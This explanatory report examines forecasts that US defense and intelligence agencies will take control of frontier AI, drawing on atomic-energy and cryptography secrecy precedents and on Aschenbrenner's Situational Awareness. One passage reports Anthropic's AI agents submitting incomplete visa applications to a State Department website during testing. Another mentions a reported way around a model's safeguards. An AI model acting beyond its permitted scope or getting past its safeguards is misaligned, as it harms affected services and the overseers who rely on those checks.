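# Forecasts that national-security agencies will take over frontier AI

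## What a takeover of frontier AI by security agencies would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Since 2024 a number of writers have forecast that control over it will pass from private companies and civilian government departments to defense and intelligence agencies, chiefly in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their strongest rivals are based. The best known forecast is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 there will be some form of government project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.

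The forecasters also write about superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. But on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The government's term therefore also covers systems such as the chatbot on its America.gov website, which is not superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

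Control of these models matters because a few of their abilities bear directly on espionage and war. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement on codebreaking. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get such tools eventually. Whoever controls a model that makes such a discovery can decide who hears about it first and whether to use it to repair systems or break into them.

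Companies have so far made many such decisions themselves. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the general public and gave it to selected firms responsible for critical software. By early June 2026 there were also reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The forecasters think governments will not leave such choices to companies for much longer.

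### The companies and the agencies

The companies train the models, choose when to release them and set the terms on which others may use them. Most depend on a few cloud providers for data centers, and those providers also have some influence. In June 2026, according to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model.

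Civilian agencies are government bodies outside defense and intelligence. The Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. It also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and which the administration renamed in autumn 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and dams defend themselves against hackers. CAISI and CISA are both short of resources. CAISI has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) noted in May that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce to budget cuts.

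The security agencies are the defense and intelligence agencies. In the United States, the main ones are the Defense Department, which runs the armed forces and which the administration calls the Department of War; the NSA, a part of that department that spies on foreign communications and protects government networks; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The White House oversees both civilian and security agencies, so moving a decision up to the president's staff does not in itself move it to a security agency.

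### Five degrees of control

Governments can have a great deal of power over a company without owning it, and the forecasts differ widely in how much power they predict. The scale below, from customer to owner, is this report's own, and no statute or agency uses it.

A customer buys AI and negotiates the terms of use. OpenAI's contracts with the Defense Department, for example, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July 2026 company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A customer this big can put heavy pressure on a supplier, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when Anthropic insisted on similar limits. But as long as the government is only a customer, the supplier can refuse and lose the sale.

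A tester examines a model before release but cannot block it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a role of this kind. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to a new model through a 30-day channel before its public release, and the NSA runs the tests. The order creates no licensing requirement. In practice, though, the distinction between testing and control is less clear. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access. If a company does not dare to withhold its model, or to release it over the testers' objections, the testers have more power than the order gives them.

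A gatekeeper can delay or bar a release, or force a model off the market. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. The government had the power to block the models without owning any part of Anthropic or managing its staff.

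An agency acting as a director gives orders about the work itself, security measures or staffing inside a company that may stay private. A mild case followed the submission of 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website by Anthropic's AI agents during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports an October television interview in which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected bodies patch their systems. That order covered one repair, which is far short of running a company. In its full form, this degree of takeover would look more like Aschenbrenner's Project, with the core researchers strictly vetted, constantly monitored and working in rooms built for classified material.

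At the top of the scale, the government owns the company or its models and appoints the people in charge. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that has run dams and power plants since the 1930s, fits this fully, and Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* takes it as a precedent for public control of computing power. A small shareholding without that authority does not count. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but a government with a few percent of the shares and no votes may have less say over a model than a gatekeeper that owns nothing. Cheng and Katzke, whose essay *Soft nationalization* is about government control that grows without ownership, told a reader that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control.

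A government can combine these degrees of control, acting as customer, tester and gatekeeper to the same company in the same month, and its relationship with each company can differ. It also doesn't have to move through the degrees in order. The Cairo Review describes a similar progression for the United States. The government first gains visibility into what the companies build, then a say over permissions, then "operational integration", and it nationalizes them outright only if all of that fails or a crisis comes. The Cairo Review puts heavy dependence on defense and intelligence contracts in the third stage, whereas this report treats buying as the lowest degree. Both placements make sense. A purchase gives the state little formal power, but once the military cannot do without a model, it will want assured access and the right to override the company, so buying may be one route to greater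 control.

On this scale, a takeover arguably begins when a security agency has a standing power to overrule the company on what it may release. It is clearly a takeover when the agency also decides what the company builds. If the agency is only a customer or a tester, the company still decides. A takeover doesn't require the agency to own the company. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and says that it need not be literal nationalization, though it might be.

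### Security reasons and security agencies

The scale measures how much power the state has, but not which part of the state has it. For example, CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, and the NSA, which is in the military, both test models. State ownership can also be civilian, as with the Tennessee Valley Authority.

A government can restrict an AI company for national-security reasons without giving any security agency power over it. Suppose Commerce Department officials learn that a new model can break into the control software of power stations, and they forbid the company to offer it abroad, citing the threat from hostile states. Their only reason is national security, but civilian officials made the decision, the company takes its objections to them, and no intelligence officer has worked with the model.

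If the Commerce officials instead had nobody who could judge the model and signed whatever a classified NSA assessment recommended, the decision would in effect have moved to the NSA, even though Commerce still formally issued it. To tell the two situations apart, an observer would have to know who did the technical work and whether the civilian officials could have reached a different conclusion, which is hard to learn from outside. The thin budgets of the civilian agencies are worth taking seriously because an agency without its own experts has to rely on someone else's judgment.

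The US government already mixes security and civilian officials in its work on AI. The director of national intelligence chairs the AI task force that Trump set up in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's frame model safety as a national-security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His account of what might be lost if security agencies took charge is fair. But secrecy alone is weak evidence that they have taken charge, because CAISI, a civilian body, has also stopped publishing its research.

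### Will it happen, should it happen, and would it be legal?

People who argue about a takeover often fail to separate predictions, recommendations and statements about the law, though each can be true without the others.

Aschenbrenner presents his forecast as "not normative, but descriptive", although he also argues at length that a government project is the least bad option. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended creating a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites that recommendation as part of a growing call for government involvement, and warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. The commission's advice is some evidence of the mood in Washington, but Congress and presidents often ignore such advice.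 Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a takeover would be a mistake, and he could be right even if one is coming.

The recommendations also differ on who should be in charge. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to expropriate the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State. Expropriation is the highest degree of control, but giving that control to the Pentagon would defeat his purpose. Some work takes no position on how likely a takeover is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, supposes that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control and examines which safety features would reduce the risks.

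What the law allows depends on the degree of takeover. An agency that only wants to be a customer usually needs just a budget and a willing seller. A president who wants to know what the companies have built can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law best known for letting the president put government orders first in line. Section 705 of the act permits surveys of industry, and Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a quarterly survey that would cover even the models companies use only internally. To control what crosses borders, a president can use export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings with foreigners in the face of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither needs a vote in Congress, whereas expropriation or nationalization does, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points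 out. So existing law would let a president take some degree of control, but probably not the highest degrees. That doesn't show that a president will try, and the legal limits may not stop one who does, since an administration in a hurry may act first and leave the courts to rule later.

### What would count as evidence

Only the prediction can be checked by watching events, and an event supports it only if the event would be surprising if the prediction were wrong. Most daily news doesn't meet this standard. The Defense Department buys aircraft, software and food from firms it does not run, so another AI contract is weak evidence of a takeover. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 memo told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI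 companies. This is also weak evidence, because agencies would want good relations with these companies whether or not a takeover was coming.

A rule requiring the NSA's consent to release any frontier model would be much better evidence of a takeover. So would mandatory security clearances for the companies' employees, or money from Congress for an AI project under military command. These would be unlikely if the companies were going to stay in charge.

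Several things would count against the prediction. Congress could give the power over releases to a civilian regulator with its own technical staff, and the forecast would then be wrong even though state control had grown a great deal. The Defense Department could keep accepting the limits that companies write into their contracts. The strongest evidence against the prediction would probably be an alarming demonstration of what a model can do, followed by a government response that gave the security agencies no larger role, because most of the forecasts depend on the idea that such a shock will bring them in.

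A takeover forecast can be scored only if it names the agency, the degree of control and the year. Aschenbrenner expects the core research team to move to a secure location in late 2026, 2027 or 2028, so his forecast will have failed if nothing like this has happened by the end of 2028. But he also writes that the government will be in charge "one way or another", and someone who relies only on that phrase could count almost any government involvement as a success.

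The next test may come from Congress. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Hearings could lead to a civilian regulator. They could also uncover evidence that Chinese spies have been inside the leading companies, and Aschenbrenner thinks such a discovery is fairly likely to set off the government project.

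## Atomic energy and cryptography: earlier state control over private research

The US government has twice tried to take control of a science because of its military value. Its control of atomic energy, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model for The Project, was so complete that for some years no private company could own a reactor or the fuel for one. The NSA spent about two decades trying to hold back university and commercial research in cryptography, but mostly failed.

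### From the Uranium Committee to a civilian commission

German scientists discovered in late 1938 that the uranium atom can split, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. In October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that Germany might build one first, President Franklin Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, and the Army and Navy each sent an officer. The first grant was only $6,000, for materials for Enrico Fermi's experiments. The physicists stayed in their universities and at first censored their own work. In April 1940 they agreed to stop publishing papers that might help Germany, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

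The Army took over in 1942, largely because the next step was to build enormous factories. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and the uranium, and firms such as DuPont built and ran the plants as contractors. Everyone on the project, in industry and in the laboratories, had to sign over their inventions to the government. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* calls all the project's information "born classified" because it was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it. The government had gone from small research grants to military ownership in less than three years.

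Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals and found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

After the Second World War, the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let active-duty military officers run a powerful atomic commission. Manhattan Project scientists lobbied hard against it. Fermi warned that the United States would lose its lead in science "unless research is free and outside of control". Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945, President Truman came to support civilian control, and the Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over the atomic program from the Army in January 1947. The armed forces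 had a liaison committee, and their civilian chiefs could take disputes to the president.

The scientists won on who would be in charge but lost on secrecy. A section of McMahon's first draft called "Dissemination of Information" made the free exchange of basic science the main principle. Early in 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had been at work on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee, which was already moving towards tighter rules, renamed the section "Control of Information" and deleted the principle.

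The most famous military takeover of a science is an awkward precedent for the takeover forecasts. The Army handed atomic energy to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, about 17 months after Hiroshima. But the commission owned the materials, built the bombs and kept most of the secrets, so government control remained strict under civilians.

### Restricted Data and private research

The 1946 act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials that fuel them, or using those materials to generate power. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official has to decide to classify, Restricted Data is secret automatically. Only the new Atomic Energy Commission could take information out of the category, so hundreds of thousands of wartime documents needed review before anyone could release them. Until at least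 the mid-1950s, the rules left little room for open work on reactors.

Critics told Congress that secrecy rules were holding back atomic research. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, proposed that atomic data should be "born free", or unclassified from the start, except in categories that Congress had named. In 1957 the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon said outsiders were afraid to publish an original thought because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was allowed.

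The act did not specify whether it covered data that a private company produced with its own money. The attorney general thought in 1947 that it probably did, but he suggested that Congress add the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. Congress never did. For years the ambiguity hardly mattered, because the companies doing atomic work wanted access to government information and accepted secrecy in their contracts to get it.

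In 1960 several companies began looking at the gas centrifuge, a machine that might produce bomb-grade uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. The commission's staff drafted rules for privately generated Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, replied in 1965 that his department was "not completely satisfied" that the law covered private data at all. The staff rewrote the rules repeatedly, but the commissioners last postponed them in 1969, and they never took effect. When KMS Industries, a Michigan company, came forward that year with laser research that could bear on hydrogen bombs, the commission returned to an older arrangement, the no-fund contract, under which the government pays nothing and the company promises to protect the information.

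Even under the strictest secrecy system the country has had, the commission preferred not to rely on the "born secret" rule against private researchers and generally got what it wanted through contracts and permits. Its lawyers were still unsure of the statute after studying it for two decades, so a similar law for AI might not settle the matter either.

### The Progressive case

The rule came before a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out through his own research how a hydrogen bomb works and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's secrets, to have the technical details checked. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and asked for them to be removed, but the magazine refused.

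The government sued to stop publication. Courts call this prior restraint, and American judges are very reluctant to allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, but that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, he also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate the issue.

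The injunction lasted less than six months. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government got a court order to stop a Berkeley student paper from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not known to have received the letter, published it. The government dropped its case on 17 September.

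The Energy Department later told Congress that it had won "court enforcement" of the Restricted Data rules. A federal judge did apply them to a private writer, but no appeals court ruled on whether the judge was right, and the secret came out anyway. The case shows that a judge frightened by the subject may block publication, and that the order may last only until somebody else works out the same thing.

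### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The government had no comparable category for codes. It had the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers any technology, but only when someone applies for a patent.

If the government has a property interest in an invention, for example because it paid for the research, the agency concerned can ask for secrecy directly. Otherwise the Patent Office screens the patent application and shows it to the defense agencies if publication might harm national security. Their reviewers may recommend secrecy, and if the head of an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner of patents must issue a secrecy order. The Patent Office is part of the Commerce Department, so a civilian office issues the order but a security agency makes the decision.

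The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to publish or disclose the invention, or to file for a patent abroad without permission. An inventor who willfully publishes can face a fine of $10,000, two years in prison or both, and may lose the application. Under the Patent Office regulations in force in 1980, dropping the application did not end the order. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce.

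Inventors also have a right to "just compensation" from the agency that requested the order, for harm caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. They can apply once the Patent Office has told them that it would otherwise grant the patent, and they can sue if the offer is too low. In practice the right was worth little. The House Committee on Government Operations found that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and that the department had denied ten of them. ITT, a large telecommunications company, got $1 million and future license fees for a radar invention in 1961, but few private inventors could afford to fight for as long as ITT did. The Defense Department also argued that an invention that only the government would buy loses no value if the government doesn't use it.

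Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a group that atomic scientists founded in 1945 to campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. By its count, the government imposed 132 new orders in fiscal 2017. Of these, 39 were what patent officials call "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest.

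The number of orders in force has risen slowly, from about 3,500 in 1980 to 5,915 at the end of fiscal 2020. A reader cites the 2020 count, a federation figure, in the comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). More recent figures are less reliable. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts new orders at only about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications. Substrate Hub's *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, but it misdates an earlier count, and 50 new orders a year could not have raised the total so fast. About 6,000 orders, or somewhat more, are probably in force.

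### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s the NSA had a near monopoly on American cryptography. Then university researchers such as Martin Hellman at Stanford began publishing new kinds of ciphers. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society of engineers warning that publishing such work might break the export laws. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer about his legal position. According to Stanford Magazine, the lawyer found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prohibit publishing unclassified research on cryptography.

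In April 1978, two secrecy orders brought the dispute into the newspapers. One covered a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented to protect computers from intruders. The other covered a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio, developed by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the letter notifying Nicolai's group gave no explanation and did not name the agency behind the order. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

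Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in open publications. He had approved the Nicolai order himself, although the agency was split. According to an internal NSA history quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post, the research directorate and the directorate that protects American communications opposed the order. One official pointed out that it was too late to "close the door" because so much about the underlying technique was already public. The directorate that intercepts foreign communications wanted secrecy, and Inman chose to err on that side. The agency's two jobs conflicted, because better public ciphers would protect Americans but also make foreigners harder to spy on.

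Inman then gave the first press interview by any NSA director. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that unrestricted private research threatened national security and that the law gave the government few ways to control it. Secrecy orders worked only if someone applied for a patent and had not already published. Export rules could stop equipment and some technical data from going abroad, but he knew of no limit on publishing inside the United States. He wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but accepted that any new restriction should cover only a small core of information, with the burden of proof on the government, judicial review and prompt compensation.

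Congress did not pass such a law. Instead the American Council on Education, a universities' association, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group whose members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In May 1980 the group voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint without committing itself to one. In 1981, over Davida's dissent, it endorsed a voluntary scheme in which authors would send sensitive papers to the NSA before publication. An advisory committee of five people with security clearances would consider any dispute. The NSA director would choose two of them and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors who ignored the scheme faced no penalty, and researchers in the field continued to publish.

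The government could also exert control through research funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project. Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money because he did not know what would happen if it later wanted to classify his work. Funding gives a security agency influence over researchers it cannot command, but only if they need the money.

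The last big dispute was over export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it, including on the internet. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, so he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by 2 to 1 in May 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

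*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suppose, and like the *Progressive* case it ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question. By then the NSA had come to favor looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) reports that even Inman later thought he should have worried less about the academics' work.

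### One training method under three sets of rules

Suppose a company, using only its own money and staff, finds a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power, and the NSA wants to keep the method from China. What could the government do?

The government could first try ordinary classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. A privately funded method meets none of these conditions. The NSA could classify its own assessment of the method, but the company could still publish the method itself. If the Pentagon paid for the work, officials could classify the method, because the company produced it for the government. They might also be able to classify it if the company's researchers used classified material to develop it.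 For AI, this is the most important limit, because the companies have paid for most of their research themselves. A company that takes on more defense contracts gives the government more information that it can classify.

The Invention Secrecy Act would help the government only if the company applied for a patent. The Patent Office could then show the application to the NSA, and the government could impose a secrecy order even if it had no stake in the work. Under the order, the company could not publish the method or explain it to a foreign partner. It could probably keep using the method, since the order forbids only disclosure, and it could claim compensation for lost licensing income. But a company that wants to keep a training method from its rivals can treat it as a trade secret and never file. If its researchers have already described the method at a conference, an order would come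 too late to keep it secret.

The Atomic Energy Act does not restrict the method either, because the method has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, their materials or nuclear power. The case would be different if the company trained a model that worked out a new design for a hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department's rules (*10 C.F.R. Subpart B*) apply to anyone who "might generate" Restricted Data. Under the government's reading of the law in the *Progressive* case, the design would be secret from the moment the model produced it, even though the work was private. The government could also argue that the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, contain Restricted Data, since anyone who had them could extract the design again. No court has ruled on a question like this.

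The broader argument is that AI advances themselves could become "born secret" if Congress passed a law modeled on the 1946 act. The case for such a law is that ordinary classification comes too late, because an official has to learn of a discovery before classifying it, and by then the researchers may have posted it online, where it can't be withdrawn. A born-secret rule would bind them from the moment of discovery.

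The history of atomic secrecy gives several reasons to doubt that similar controls would work for AI research. Congress would need to define which AI research is dangerous, but Davida told the House in 1980 that computer science often has little difference between theory and application. The same mathematics is used to train codebreaking and translation models. Even the Atomic Energy Commission never settled whether its secrecy rule covered private data. A law that stopped private researchers from publishing mathematics would also conflict with the First Amendment, and it would not bind researchers in other countries. Congress could pass such a law after a bad enough shock, but it would probably be easier to restrict a narrow set of abilities, such as weapons design, than AI research in general.

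A president who did not want to wait for Congress might copy the no-fund contract. AI companies often want things from the government, such as classified information about Chinese hackers or permission to do classified work, and officials could ask for secrecy about certain methods in return. Because the company would consent, such an agreement would avoid much of the constitutional argument. Export controls, which the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, are a separate power that does not depend on classification.

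### Why control held for the atom and eroded for codes

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and in the 1940s only a government would pay for the factories that made them. The government could therefore control the bomb by controlling the factories, regardless of what scientists knew. Nearly every American expert already worked for the state when Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so the law mostly continued an existing arrangement. There was also hardly any civilian market at first. Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954, when companies wanted to build power reactors.

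The knowledge itself was much harder to keep secret. The Senate committee behind the 1946 act wrote that other nations "can and will discover" the same facts, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all did. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on inspecting materials rather than on hiding ideas.

Cryptography did not depend on a scarce material like uranium. Someone with a good idea and an ordinary computer could build a strong cipher, and by the 1990s banks, software companies and internet shops all wanted strong ciphers. The researchers worked for universities and did not need the NSA's permission, its data or, in most cases, its money. Foreign firms could sell whatever American firms could not. The agency's remaining powers covered patents and exports, but a determined researcher could avoid the patent controls and challenge the export controls in court.

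Frontier AI resembles both atomic energy and cryptography. Training the strongest models takes chips and data centers that only a few companies can afford, and a government can find, guard or seize these much as it did the uranium plants. The training methods are more like ciphers, because researchers can remember them and take them to a new employer. If the precedents are any guide, a government that wants lasting control would do better to concentrate on the data centers and model weights than on the ideas, and even that would work only while frontier training stays so expensive.

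## Situational Awareness: the forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the U.S. government to take control of AI, as it did with atomic technology, rather than leave it to private developers, as it eventually did with cryptography. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, after about a year at the company. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak of sensitive information. In June 2024 he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund alongside it.

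*Situational Awareness* concludes that the government will lead an AGI effort, which it calls The Project. It argues that AI systems will keep improving until they can do AI research themselves, and that this research will soon produce superintelligence, which would let its owner defeat any rival's armed forces. Scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that this is about to happen, and the government will take charge. These last two steps are political predictions, and a reader can doubt them while accepting the technical ones.

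### From better models to automated research

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, Aschenbrenner measures progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. He estimates that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. In his comparison, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student over the same period. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and therefore a similar jump in ability.

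Aschenbrenner's best guess is that computation and efficiency combined will grow 100,000-fold over four years, ten times what his trends imply. He estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, which makes a 10,000-fold increase over that period. The extra factor of ten has to come from something faster than the trend, such as a training cluster that costs more than $100 billion. He calls a cluster of that size plausible, but thinks one costing tens of billions is very likely.

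He also expects large gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps from models. A model that could reason step by step, operate a computer and work on one task for weeks would be a "drop-in remote worker". By AGI he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, which he calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He admits that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if companies run out of text to train on.

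In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) says he thinks that once AI can do AI research, 100 million automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in training methods into about a year. He finds a slower schedule more realistic. In that schedule, automated engineers with blind spots speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that can do more than 90 percent of the work speed it up at least threefold, and by 2028 or 2029 progress is ten times as fast and leads to superintelligence.

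The argument depends on whether more researchers would bring faster progress. Aschenbrenner reasons that training methods became about 100 times as efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If efficiency grows by a larger factor than research effort, and the gains can be turned into more automated researchers, progress speeds up. But he attributes all the gains to researchers. On his own figures, the computation used for training also grew about a hundredfold in four years, and researchers need computing power for their experiments. His friend James Bradbury objected, on similar grounds, that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier progress, probably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner accepts that computing power is probably the most important bottleneck, but he thinks automated researchers could use it at least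 ten times as well by making fewer mistakes and running only the most informative experiments.

### Why superintelligence would matter to the military

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, he notes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligent systems could do decades of weapons research in a few years, a country with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might have the same kind of superiority.

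He also says that such a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built. The forecast of a takeover depends on American officials believing that the guesses might be right and that China might build such weapons first, even if the guesses turn out to be wrong.

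Aschenbrenner gives several reasons to take China seriously, though he put its best models of 2024 level with those of second-tier American labs. China could make good enough chips, even if they cost more to use. Over a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and the largest training clusters will need enormous amounts of power. He thinks it could also steal the training methods it lacked, because American labs guard their secrets badly. In June 2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction because successful spying leaves little public evidence.

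### Covid and the awakening of Washington

Aschenbrenner bases the political part of his forecast on an analogy with early 2020. In Situational Awareness, he recalls thinking in late February that Covid cases were clearly growing exponentially, while almost nobody in authority took this seriously. Within a few weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects that most people will likewise ignore AI's rapid progress until the danger is close, and that the government will then react crudely and on a huge scale.

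The comparison with Covid is good evidence that Congress can find trillions of dollars quickly when it is frightened, but weaker evidence about who would be in charge. The government spent heavily on vaccines during the pandemic, yet drug companies still developed and made them, and no security agency took those companies over. Full hospitals also made the danger of Covid obvious, whereas officials may find it much harder to judge whether a company is six months or six years from superintelligence.

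Aschenbrenner's other precedent is the atomic bomb. Many physicists at first dismissed the idea, then changed their minds as results came in. The American government acted once most of them agreed, but slowly. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, yet the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

He thinks agreement about AGI will build gradually among leading scientists, executives and officials as models improve, AI revenues soar and agents take over software work. Along the way he expects shocks that would make the military importance of AI impossible to ignore:

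- a demonstration that AI can help novices make biological weapons
- an AI system that hacks critical systems on its own
- a large Chinese AGI effort
- the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading American labs

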